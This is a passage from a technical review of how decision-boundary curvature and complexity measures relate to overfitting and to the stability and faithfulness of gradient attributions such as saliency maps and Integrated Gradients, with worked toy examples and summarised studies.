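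These examples rule out a general law, but trained networks might still follow the textbook pattern most of the time. Several groups have looked for it.

### Scores computed from boundary points

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a complexity score for two-class models. They take one training input from each class and move along the line between them in small steps, keeping the point where the model's probability is closest to one half. Repeating this for many pairs gives a cloud of points on or near the boundary. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions in which the cloud varies most, with an eigenvalue for the amount of variation in each. If q_k is the share of the total variation in direction k, the score is

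−Σ_k q_k log q_k / log D

The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction.

The score can miss small bends when it is computed over the whole boundary. Points spread evenly along the wavy boundary score 0.11, but so do points along x2 = 0.1 cos(πx1), a single gentle wave with a peak curvature of about 1 instead of 40. Guan and Loew noticed a similar problem with round boundaries, so they also computed local scores. For these, they draw lines from one input to a second input of the other class and to that second input's nearest neighbours, which gives points on a small section of the boundary.

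They compared two networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and three on photographs of cats and dogs. All fitted their training data well, with accuracies above 99 percent on the first dataset and above 95 percent on the second. Dropout, which appears in the table, switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Mean local score |
|---|---|---|---|
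| Breast cancer | Three small layers with dropout | 97.0% | 0.087 |
| Breast cancer | One layer of 1,000 units | 92.1% | 0.113 |
| Cats and dogs | Three convolutional layers with dropout | 73.0% | 0.850 |
| Cats and dogs | One convolutional layer | 62.6% | 0.877 |
| Cats and dogs | No convolutional layers | 58.3% | 0.887 |

On both datasets, networks with lower scores had higher test accuracy. Guan and Loew report p-values near zero, but these come from comparing thousands of local scores per network, so they are evidence that the networks' scores differ, not that the scores predict accuracy. The evidence for prediction comes from only five networks, and random scores would have ranked the networks correctly within both datasets one time in twelve.

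It is also doubtful that the score measures bending. The cat and dog networks had about 2,048 training pictures with 67,500 features each, so a flat boundary could have fitted all of them. Flat boundaries can also have very different scores. In three dimensions, points spread evenly over a plane score 0.63, but the score falls to 0.05 if they spread ten times as far in one direction along the plane as in the other. Guan and Loew warn that the score is meaningless for a single model and that sparse points can miss bumps between them.

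In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead measure the boundary's size, which is a length when there are two features and a surface area when there are three. The inputs within a small distance r of a boundary form a thin tube around it, and the tube's volume is roughly proportional to r times the boundary's size. They estimate that volume by drawing random inputs from a chosen region and counting how many change class after a single gradient step of size r in the ℓ∞ norm.

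They varied the dropout rate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Among convolutional networks, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate. For fully connected networks, which don't use the arrangement of pixels, the relationship varied by dataset.

Burfitt and colleagues found that when training continued long past the best test loss, gradients away from the boundary often shrank to zero, so the method's gradient step failed. The method could therefore make an overfitted network's boundary seem smaller than it is, especially in regions far from the training data.

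Two boundaries of the same length can differ in curvature, and the more sharply curved one can have the smaller error. The wavy boundary is 1.68 times as long as a straight one. Halving the wave's height and doubling its frequency would leave that length unchanged but halve the error and double the peak curvature, from 40 to 80.

### Disagreement between training runs

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are usually random, so the boundary can differ from one training run to the next. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) measures this difference as the variability V, the probability that two separately trained networks give different classes to an input drawn from the data distribution.

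With two classes, V sets a minimum for the error. If a share q of runs misclassifies a given input, two runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaging over inputs gives a lower bound on the average error R, provided that R is at most one half:

R ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2V)) / 2

If two runs disagree on 10 percent of inputs, the average error must be at least 5.3 percent.

Lei and colleagues estimated V for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using 100,000 synthetic images from generators trained on the two datasets. V closely followed test error as training went on and as they enlarged the training set. They then trained 25 plain convolutional networks and 25 ResNets of different widths and depths, five times each. Networks with lower V were more accurate, with rank correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of five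 networks, and computing V requires no labels.

But V gives no matching upper bound on the error. If every run produced the straight boundary at x2 = 0.5, V would be zero even though every run would misclassify 25 percent of inputs. An underfitted model can therefore look ideal by this measure.

V also doesn't measure the boundary's shape. Two runs that both produced the wavy boundary would disagree on about 4 percent of inputs if the crests fell in random positions, but they would never disagree if the same wrong labels put the crests in the same places every time. In practice, V rose with the share of wrong labels even though those labels were the same in every run, so real networks do not all fit them in the same way.

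Lei and colleagues argue against using curvature to define complexity. In their view, a strongly curved boundary results from a hard classification task and does not itself cause poor generalisation. At the least, this means that a difference in curvature between models trained on different data is weak evidence of which one overfits.

### A signal in the weights

Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, study the boundary through the network's weights. Their Hessian contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs, as in the Hessian used to compute curvature. Its leading eigenvectors are the weight changes that raise the training loss fastest near a minimum.

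For a given input, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, treating the predicted class as the correct label, and measure the angle between this gradient and each eigenvector. On datasets with two features, the gradients of inputs near the boundary were almost parallel to one of the leading eigenvectors, and their direction usually reversed across the boundary. Different eigenvectors matched different sections of the boundary, and boundaries with more bends involved more eigenvectors.

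Their complexity measure, G, is the share of eigenvectors whose average alignment with the training inputs exceeds a small threshold, usually around 0.01. To produce overfitted networks, they started training from weights that already fitted random labels, or from very large weights. The table compares G with the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), which researchers have often used to predict generalisation. Lower values of either should mean better generalisation.

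| Data | Starting weights | G | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated classes | Ordinary | 0.055 | 0.176 |
| Three simulated classes | Large | 0.114 | 0.021 |
| Three simulated classes | Fitted to random labels | 0.156 | 0.003 |
| Digits 0, 1 and 7 | Ordinary | 0.037 | 6.288 |
| Digits 0, 1 and 7 | Fitted to random labels | 0.109 | 0.945 |

G was lowest for the ordinary networks, which generalised best, and the trace put the networks in the opposite order. The networks had only about 100,000 weights, because the method needs the full Hessian. Sabanayagam and colleagues could compare G with the visible boundary only on data with two features, so the link between G and boundary shape is less direct for the digits.

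They also describe two weaknesses of G. It can miss bends far from any training input. On a simulated checkerboard, it was also nearly the same for two boundaries with very different margins (distances to the nearest training inputs). The straighter boundary had the narrower margin, and they judged that it generalised less well.

### Flat boundaries in another space

In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) reports that well-trained deep networks have nearly linear boundaries despite having so many weights. Yao trained the image network VGG19 on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training picture correctly. In the plots, the boundary between cats and dogs looked complicated late in training, when training accuracy was above 99 percent, but this complexity disappeared by the end.

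These boundaries are in the space of the network's last hidden-layer features, not the input space. Yao took the 512 numbers that this layer computes for each picture of a cat or dog and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis. To colour a point on the plane, Yao averaged the features of nearby training pictures and passed the average to the network's final layer.

That final layer is linear, so the score difference between cat and dog is a linear function of the 512 features. The boundary in the full feature space is therefore flat at every stage of training, whether the network is good or bad. The structure that appeared and disappeared in the plots must come from how the pictures were arranged in feature space and how the plots reduced that space to a plane. The plots show the network separating the two classes more cleanly as training continues, but they give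 no information about the boundary's curvature in input space.

A flat boundary in feature space did not guarantee good generalisation either. The final training plot showed cats and dogs cleanly separated, yet the network recognised only about 87 percent of the cats in the test set.

### Changes with training time and model size

Too much capacity alone does not seem to explain contorted boundaries, because larger networks do not always have higher test error. Test error often follows a pattern called double descent, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defines as error that falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. Training loss is close to zero near the start of the second fall. The pattern also occurs in linear models and random forests.

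In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) tracked how the input space changes over this pattern. They took planes through three training images with the same label and recorded the predicted class at 2,500 points on each plane. Fragmentation is the number of separate class regions on a plane, averaged over 500 planes. They measured it for convolutional networks of many widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with either the original labels or 10 percent of the labels changed.

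Fragmentation closely followed test error, rising to a peak and then falling in the widest networks. The peak was more pronounced with the changed labels. The 2021 survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* describes an earlier study that found the same result for ResNet-18.

Among these networks, a less fragmented input space went with better generalisation, as textbooks assume. The results weaken another textbook assumption, that fitting noise by itself makes the whole boundary contorted. Networks near the peak and much wider networks can both fit the wrong labels, but the wider ones did so with less fragmentation.

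Nobody has established why the extra width helps. Mouton and colleagues cite a hypothesis that networks at the peak develop oscillations unnecessary for fitting the data. They also ruled out growing weights as the cause of the fragmentation.

*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input also peaks near the size at which networks first fit all their training data. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) finds that the sharpness of the training loss around training inputs correlates strongly with test error. Both results concern the loss, which can change sharply across a flat boundary, so neither shows that the boundary bends more.

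A similar rise and fall can happen within a single training run. With 20 percent wrong labels, Lei and colleagues found that both test error and the variability between runs fell, rose and fell again as training continued, most clearly on CIFAR-10. A measurement taken partway through training may therefore be of little use for judging the finished model.

The correlation weakens when the networks differ in more than width. Mouton and colleagues tested fragmentation on a benchmark that scores how well a measure ranks trained networks by the gap between their training and test accuracy, with 100 for a perfect measure. Fragmentation averaged 17 on the test tasks, ranging from 2.5 to 37. A version based on the area covered by unexpected classes averaged 26, and the best measure they compared, which uses distances to the boundary, averaged 27. These averages are well above zero but far too low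 for any of the measures to replace a test set.

### Wrong labels bend the boundary locally

Fragmentation combines the complexity of the overall boundary with that of small regions around wrongly labelled pictures. With 10 percent wrong labels, about 27 percent of the planes pass through at least one such picture. A small region around that picture adds to the count even if the rest of the boundary is smooth.

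Such a region can be very sharply curved and barely reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has the correct boundary x2 = 0 on the square used in the wavy example, plus a circular island of the wrong class around one wrongly labelled point. If the island's radius is 0.01, its boundary has a curvature of 100, but it covers only 0.008 percent of the square. Shrinking the radius to 0.001 raises the curvature to 1,000 but lowers test error, because the island then covers only 0.00008 percent of the square.

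This is an extreme case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels perfectly but does well on new data. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that the wrong labels can still make nearby inputs vulnerable to small changes.

In their theorem, N balls of radius ρ cover a share c_1 of the data. All the data in one ball belong to a single class, and each ball contains at least a share c_2/N of the data. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

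N / (η c_2) × ln(N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a wrongly labelled training point. A model that fits all the training labels puts that point in the wrong class. Any other input in the same ball is at most 2ρ away from it, so a change of that length is enough to cause an error. At least a share c_1 of the data is therefore vulnerable, whatever the shape of the boundary.

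For example, if ten balls each contain a tenth of the data and 1 percent of the labels are wrong, about 5,300 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable with 95 percent probability. But the theorem is worrying only if ρ is small. When inputs have thousands of features, a modest number of balls may have to be so wide that 2ρ is not a small change.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the prediction with training data made by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1. With enough noise, test error stayed close to zero over a range of wrong-label rates, while error under small, deliberately chosen changes to the inputs rose considerably. In a two-dimensional view of the network's features, most of the altered inputs that it misclassified lay close to wrongly labelled training points. Far fewer altered inputs were misclassified early in training, before the network had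 fitted the wrong labels.

Adversarial training reduced this memorisation but did not eliminate it. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 15 percent. A standard network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones. Roughly 8,100 of the random labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

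It may be possible to find memorised points through curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, compute the curvature of the loss with respect to the input at each training example and average it over training. The examples with the highest average curvature were often mislabelled, unusual or in conflict with similar examples. When they deliberately changed some labels, ranking examples by average curvature separated the changed ones well from the rest. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) develops a theory connecting memorisation and input curvature.

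But loss curvature also depends on how close the example is to the boundary, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary bends around the example. In the linear example, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian falls from 6.25 on the boundary to 0.17 at a distance of 1. An example that the network takes a long time to learn may just spend more of training near the boundary. The method of Garg and colleagues is therefore useful for finding labels to check, but it doesn't measure the boundary's shape.

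### When a boundary is too simple

A boundary can also be accurate and still too simple. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with small clusters of data centred on grid points. Clusters at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on belong to one class, and those at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on belong to the other.

The straight line x2 = x1 + 0.5 passes within 0.354 of every cluster centre, while a staircase that runs halfway between neighbouring clusters of different classes stays 0.5 away from every centre. Both boundaries have zero test error if the clusters are small enough, but the staircase is more robust, even though it has a right-angled corner at every step.

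Sanyal and colleagues argue that standard training tends to produce simpler boundaries. On simulated clusters, ordinary networks learned boundaries that were much simpler and had narrower margins than those of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. Adversarial training produced a more complex boundary with a wider margin than standard training did.

Their CIFAR-100 experiment fits this argument but does not test it directly, because they did not measure the boundary's shape. The dataset groups its 100 classes into broader categories. A network trained on the 100 detailed labels and then used to predict the broader categories was harder to fool than one trained on the broader categories alone.

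Other studies of adversarial training seem to contradict them. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two convex functions made of flat pieces. The boundary is where the two functions are equal, which allows an exact count of its flat pieces. The calculation is practical only for very small networks, so the paper uses data with two features.

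On two interlocking spirals, standard networks averaged 377 boundary pieces and 93.6 percent test accuracy, while adversarially trained networks averaged 259 pieces and 99.4 percent. This matches the textbook picture, but the untrained networks, which had only 90 pieces and about 50 percent accuracy, do not. On an easier dataset, standard networks had 43 pieces and adversarially trained ones had 36, yet both reached 100 percent accuracy. In most runs, the number of pieces rose and then fell during training.

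The number of pieces in a boundary does not measure its curvature, because the count does not account for the lengths of the pieces or the angles between them. A circle approximated by 1,000 sides counts as ten times as complex as one with 100, although the two shapes are almost identical. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that the count leaves out such details.

The table shows how adversarial training changed three measures of complexity, and what happened to test accuracy.

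| Study and data | Measure | Change in measure | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piwek and colleagues, spirals | Number of boundary pieces | Fell from 377 to 259 | Rose from 93.6% to 99.4% |
| Paiton and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Principal curvatures | Became smaller | Fell from 95.25% to 90.83% |
| Lei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Variability between runs | Rose | Fell |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary became flatter but less repeatable, so training does not simply raise or lower a single property called "complexity". The direction of the change can also depend on the data. Adversarial training could remove unnecessary bends from the boundary between the spirals, but widening the margin on the grid of clusters required extra corners.

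The CIFAR-10 result also contradicts the idea that a flatter boundary means a more accurate model. On MNIST, the two networks that Paiton and colleagues compared had almost identical test accuracies, 98.59 and 98.56 percent, even though the training method again affected their boundaries. Someone who compared only curvature could mistake a difference in training method for a difference in generalisation. Paiton and colleagues did not deliberately train overfitted networks and leave the relationship between curvature and overfitting to future work.

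Adversarial training can even cause underfitting in the ordinary sense. Sanyal and colleagues report that, for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, training against changes of ℓ2 length up to 1 lowered training accuracy from 99.98 to 86.03 percent and test accuracy from 95.25 to 81.62 percent. The gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed, so most of the loss in test accuracy came from a poorer fit to the training data. They attribute part of that loss to rare but correctly labelled examples, which the network ignored along with some of the wrong labels.

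### What a curvature reading can support

A curvature measurement describes how the boundary bends at one place and scale. It cannot show whether the bend is correct, because that depends on the true classes of nearby inputs.

Training and held-out error rates are more direct evidence of underfitting and overfitting than the boundary's shape. A high training error means the model underfits, even if its boundary is very contorted. A low training error with a much higher held-out error means it overfits, even if its boundary looks flat. In the wavy example, the model would misclassify about 32 of 1,000 held-out inputs, give or take 6, which is enough to distinguish it from a perfect model. The peak curvature is 40 whether the wave is a mistake or the correct boundary.

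Curvature is more informative in comparisons than as a single value. If two models share their data, architecture and training method, but one has a boundary that bends much more sharply at the same inputs and step size, that model's held-out error is worth checking first. Unusually sharp bends near particular training examples are a reason to check those examples' labels.

Held-out error can miss very small misclassified regions. The island of radius 0.01 would cause an average of 0.08 errors in 1,000 held-out inputs. Searching for the nearest boundary point from inputs close to the island could still find it, so boundary distances are worth reporting alongside held-out error when small changes to an input matter.

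## How curvature and poor fit affect gradient attributions

A gradient attribution can mislead in two ways. The gradient may change direction so quickly that a map computed at one input does not hold for nearby inputs. The model may also have learned the wrong rule, in which case even an exact and stable gradient describes that wrong rule. Low curvature limits the first problem but does little about the second.

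### How fast a gradient can turn

Dividing the gradient by its length does not change the relative importance of any feature, and the result is the normal of the level surface through the input. Dombrowski and colleagues used this fact in 2019 to bound how much a saliency map can change. Along that surface, the normal turns at a rate set by the principal curvatures. For two inputs p and q on the same surface, they prove that

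‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ_max × d(p, q) ≤ β C × d(p, q)

Here d is the length of the shortest path between p and q within the surface, and κ_max is the largest absolute principal curvature on the piece of surface under consideration. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The network uses softplus activations with sharpness β, so it has no kinks.
2. Both inputs lie in a small ball around p, and the part of the surface inside that ball is in one piece.
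3. The gradient's length never falls below some positive number c on that part of the surface.

The proof first bounds the input Hessian. The second derivative of softplus is proportional to β, so the Hessian is at most β times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. Dividing this bound by c, the minimum gradient norm, gives a bound on every principal curvature. The normal turns by at most κ_max per unit of distance, and adding up these turns along the shortest path gives the result.

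Only the first inequality is informative, because the constant C grows very fast with depth. C contains 1/c as well as the weight norms. For ten layers whose weight matrices each have a norm of 10, the largest term in the sum is 10²⁰. Two unit vectors never differ by more than 2, so every pair satisfies a bound of that size.

Even the first inequality can be loose. In the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), the level surface through (0, 0.5) has a crest at (π/40, 0.6). The path between these points along the surface is 0.132 long, and the normal turns by 63 degrees along it, so the unit normals at the two ends differ by a vector of length 1.05. With κ_max = 40, the theorem's bound on that length is 5.3, because it uses the curvature at the crest for the whole path.

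The inequality also gives a lower bound on curvature. If the normal changes by 1.05 over a path of length 0.132, the curvature must reach at least 1.05 / 0.132, or about 8, somewhere along the path. A large change in a saliency map over a short path therefore means that the surface bends sharply. But the path has to follow the surface, and it may be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs.

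Large changes of this kind occur in trained networks. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. By changing a photograph in barely visible ways, they made its attribution map closely resemble the map of an unrelated photograph. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

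These were ReLU networks, whose level surfaces have infinite curvature at the kinks, so the theorem sets no finite limit on how much their maps can change. It explains why a large change is possible but doesn't predict its size. Replacing ReLU with a smooth enough softplus recovered the original maps, which is indirect evidence that curvature was responsible.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the requirement that both inputs lie on one level surface. They bound the change in the raw gradient along any path:

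‖∇S(x) − ∇S(x′)‖ ≤ H_max × (length of the path)

where H_max is the largest norm of the input Hessian. The path can now be a straight line. From (0, 0.5) to (π/40, 0.5) in the wavy example, the bound is 40 × 0.079 = 3.1, and the actual change is 2.

Unlike the curvature, the Hessian depends on the scale of the output, so a small Hessian norm is good evidence of a stable attribution map only if the gradient is not also small.

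The same paper measured the stability of attributions under random noise on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the input range and lowered accuracy only mildly. In a standard ReLU network, the correlation between attributions before and after adding noise averaged 0.32 for saliency maps and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. Saliency maps can therefore be unstable even when nobody designed the input change to alter them.

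### The surface through the input is not the boundary

The surface in the 2019 theorem passes through the input, which may be far from any decision boundary. In the wavy example the distinction does not matter, because every level surface of F is a copy of the boundary shifted up or down. Other models lack this property. Consider

G = x2 (1 − 0.1 sin(20 x1))

The factor in brackets is always positive, so the boundary of G is the straight line x2 = 0. If this line is also the true boundary, G makes no errors. Yet at the input (0, 1), G has a value of 1 and a gradient of (−2, 1), the same as the wavy model. The level surface of G through that input reaches a curvature of about 49, even though the boundary of G is straight.

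Conversely, the model x2 − 0.1 (1 − x2) sin(20 x1) has a wavy boundary, but its level surface through (0, 1) is a straight line and its gradient there is (0, 1). In these cases, the gradient at (0, 1) alone cannot distinguish a wavy boundary from a flat one. A stable map shows that the level surfaces near the input are fairly flat, and an unstable one shows that they bend, but neither shows the shape of the boundary.

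### A bound for one-layer models

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a stability bound for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a fixed weight vector and H is a smooth function of one number. The gradient is H′(w·x) w. Between two inputs, only the factor H′ can change, and it changes by at most the largest value of |H″| times the change in w·x. This gives

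‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

They conclude that gradient attributions are stable when the score has low curvature. The inequality is correct, but the gradient in this model always lies along w, so its size and sign can change while the ratio between any two features' weights stays fixed.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and let H be the logistic function. The gradient is (0.75, 1) at (0, 0) and (0.21, 0.28) at (0.3, 0.4), a change of length 0.90, which is within the bound of 1.20. Both maps give the second feature four thirds of the weight of the first, so they would look identical if each were rescaled to the same brightness.

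The level surfaces of such a model are flat, so the "curvature" in the bound is only the second derivative of the activation. The 2019 theorem correctly gives zero change in the normal for this model.

Bhusal and colleagues also bound Integrated Gradients with baseline b:

‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (max|H′| ‖w‖ + ½ max|H″| ‖w‖² ‖x − b‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

This bound is also correct. Each feature's attribution is (x_i − b_i) w_i times a factor that all features share. The ranking can change only because the features have moved relative to the baseline, not because of the shape of H.

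Adding a second unit allows the gradient to change direction. The wavy model is the sum of two single-unit functions, one of x2 and one of x1, and its gradient combines their two fixed directions in proportions that vary with the input. Trained networks have many units, so the one-layer bound cannot explain why their maps rank pixels differently for nearly identical images. Bhusal and colleagues use the bound to motivate changes in training, which they test on deeper networks, so the evidence for those changes has to come from the tests.

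### An overfitted model with few errors

A low error rate guarantees little about a model's gradients, as the wavy model shows. It misclassifies only about 3 percent of inputs spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 on each axis.

Yet its gradient, (−2 cos(20 x1), 1), differs in direction from the true normal by about 47 degrees on average and by up to 63 degrees. A saliency map ranks x1 above x2 wherever |cos(20 x1)| exceeds one half, which is true for about two thirds of all inputs, even though x1 is irrelevant to the true class.

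The gradient can tilt just as far when the error is much lower. A ripple of height A and frequency ω causes an error proportional to A, a slope proportional to Aω and a curvature proportional to Aω². If the ripple were a hundredth as high and a hundred times as frequent, the error would fall to 0.03 percent, but the gradient would still tilt by up to 63 degrees and the peak curvature would rise from 40 to 4,000. Therefore, no test accuracy below 100 percent guarantees that a model's gradients point in roughly the right direction without an assumption about how smooth the model is.

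Integrated Gradients does much better on the same model. At (1, 0.5), the plain gradient is about (−0.82, 1), which gives x1 45 percent of the total weight. With baseline (0, 0), the Integrated Gradients attributions are

- x1: −0.1 sin(20) ≈ −0.09
- x2: 0.5

The straight path from the baseline crosses about three full waves in x1, and the positive and negative slopes mostly cancel, so x1's share of the attribution falls to 15 percent. Because the attributions must add up to the change in the score, the ripple can contribute at most its height of 0.1, however steep it is.

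The remaining problems occur near the true boundary, where x2 contributes little. At (1, 0.05), the attributions are −0.09 for x1 and 0.05 for x2, so x1 ranks first. This happens for about 6 percent of inputs in the square, compared with two thirds for the saliency map. The model misclassifies half of the 6 percent, and for that half the attribution is informative because the ripple caused the mistake.

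The result depends on the baseline and on the model's simple form. The baseline (0, 0) lies at the middle height of the ripple, but from a baseline at a crest, the ripple could contribute up to 0.2. Because F is a sum of separate terms for x1 and x2, neither feature can affect the other's attribution. In a network whose features interact, the slopes along the path may not cancel as fully.

### An underfitted model with stable attributions

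Now suppose that the true boundary is the parabola x2 = x1², with class 1 above it, and that the model can learn only a horizontal line:

F = x2 − c

With inputs spread evenly over the same square, the best choice is c = 0.25, which misclassifies 12.5 percent of them. The gradient is (0, 1) at every input. All the level surfaces are flat, so both bounds on the gradient's change are zero and the saliency map is perfectly stable.

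It is also faithful, because x1 has no effect on this model's output. But the normal of the true boundary at (x1, x1²) points along (−2x1, 1), so x1 should have more weight than x2 where |x1| is greater than 0.5. At (1, 1), the model's gradient is 63 degrees from the true normal. This matches the largest tilt in the wavy example, but here the model's boundary has no curvature that would reveal the problem.

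At the input (1, 0.5), the true class is 2, because 0.5 is below the parabola, but the model predicts class 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives x1 an attribution of 0 and x2 an attribution of 0.5, even though the prediction is wrong because the model ignores x1. The derivative with respect to x1 is zero everywhere, so every attribution built from these gradients gives x1 a value of 0. Adding noise or averaging along a different path would not change this.

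If other evidence shows that x1 matters, the zero can still be useful because it reveals that the model hasn't learned to use x1. Without that evidence, a reader would wrongly conclude from the map that x1 doesn't matter.

### Three standards for an attribution

Judging these examples requires three separate standards. An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. It is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. It agrees with the true rule if it gives weight to the features that determine the true class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes the gradient, which gives the exact relative effects of tiny changes to single pixels, from a list of the true causes of a prediction.

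| Attribution | Stable? | Faithful to the model? | Agrees with the true rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map of the wavy model | No | Yes, for tiny changes | No, for most inputs |
| Integrated Gradients of the wavy model at (1, 0.5) | Fairly | Yes, for the change from the baseline | Nearly |
| Saliency map of the model x2 − 0.25 | Yes | Yes | No, it omits x1 |
| The fixed map (0, 1), whatever the wavy model computes | Yes | No | Yes |

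The last row is a map that someone could draw without looking at the model. It is steady and highlights the right feature, but it doesn't help explain why the wavy model makes a mistake. A test of one standard is therefore weak evidence about the other two. Smoothing an attribution can move it from the first row towards the last.

### Gradients and the data manifold

When inputs have thousands of features, real ones usually occupy only a small part of the input space. For example, most combinations of pixel values look like static, and researchers commonly assume that photographs lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The manifold's tangent space at an image contains the small changes that keep the image realistic. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) propose that an attribution is more structured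 and explanatory the closer it lies to the tangent space.

The wavy model shows why the manifold could matter. If every real input had x1 = 0, where the wave has height zero, the model would make no errors and no training example would reveal the wave. The gradient would still be (−2, 1) at every input. Its larger component, −2, points off the manifold, in a direction the data contain no information about. Projecting the gradient onto the manifold would leave (0, 1), the correct normal.

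To measure alignment, Bordt and colleagues project an attribution E onto the tangent space and compute

‖projection of E‖ / ‖E‖

This fraction is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a random vector, the fraction is about √(k/D), where k is the dimension of the manifold. For the gradient in the example with x1 = 0, it is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

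Nobody knows the manifold of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues made datasets for which they could compute one. They trained a network called an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit to 10 numbers and then rebuild it. They then fed new sets of 10 numbers into the half that rebuilds images, which produced new digits on a 10-dimensional manifold in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space. The derivatives of each new image with respect to its 10 numbers span the manifold's tangent space at that image.

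| Attribution on the generated digits | Average fraction in the tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random vector | about 0.10 |
| Gradient, standard model | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, standard model | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarially trained model | 0.68 |

All three attributions scored clearly above chance. But a fraction of 0.31 means only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space, and even a fraction of 0.68 leaves more than half of it outside. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on all six datasets, which included chest X-rays and photographs of retinas.

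Thirty students compared images without knowing what the images were. Shown the two parts of an attribution, they called the part in the tangent space more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other part. Between two attributions of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger fraction in the tangent space by 315 to 143, with the rest undecided. On CIFAR-10, they judged by 217 to 36 that the gradient times the input highlighted the object better than the gradient alone.

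The study supports a link between alignment and visible structure. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because multiplying a gradient by the image can make the image's outlines appear in the map, whatever the model does. None of the comparisons tested whether the preferred map was more faithful. In the 2023 workshop version, Bordt and colleagues state the hypothesis more cautiously, claiming that alignment makes attributions match human perception.

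In the longer version, Bordt and colleagues say that alignment is not enough for a good explanation. A random vector from the tangent space has visible structure and a perfect alignment score, but it has no connection to the model. They propose that alignment is necessary, but one of their theorems gives a reason to doubt this.

The theorem shows that a classifier can have zero test error while its gradient lies in the tangent space for almost half of the inputs and is perpendicular to it for almost half. In the proof, the data lie on a closed curve that runs parallel to the x1 axis for half of its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The class is the sign of x1, and the classifier's gradient points along x1 everywhere.

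Bordt and colleagues present this as a failure of alignment. But the gradient in their example picks out x1, the one feature that determines the class, so it is faithful and agrees with the true rule. This holds even where its alignment score is zero and no small realistic change to the input affects x1. Whether alignment is necessary thus depends on whether an explanation should describe small realistic changes to this input or the rule that separates the classes.

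Alignment is also uninformative when the data fill the space. In the original wavy and parabola examples, inputs cover the whole square, so every attribution scores 1, including misleading ones.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect alignment to robustness. They add small random noise to an input and compare the squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise with the squared change from all of it. As the noise shrinks, this ratio approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. In the example with x1 = 0, that share is 4/5. A model's gradients therefore lie on the manifold exactly when the model is insensitive to tiny off-manifold changes.

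They also argue that the data manifold is too broad a target, because the background in a photograph of a cat, for example, can change realistically without affecting the class. They call the parts that carry information about the class the signal, and prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie in the signal alone. Using the signal as the target comes closer to agreement with the true rule, but it requires a clean separation between signal and background, which they acknowledge some datasets lack.

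### Attribution quality as the fit changes

Few experiments measure how attributions change as a model becomes overfitted or underfitted. None of those described here both increases overfitting alone, with the data and architecture fixed, and scores the attributions against a known correct answer, but they give partial evidence about each of the three standards.

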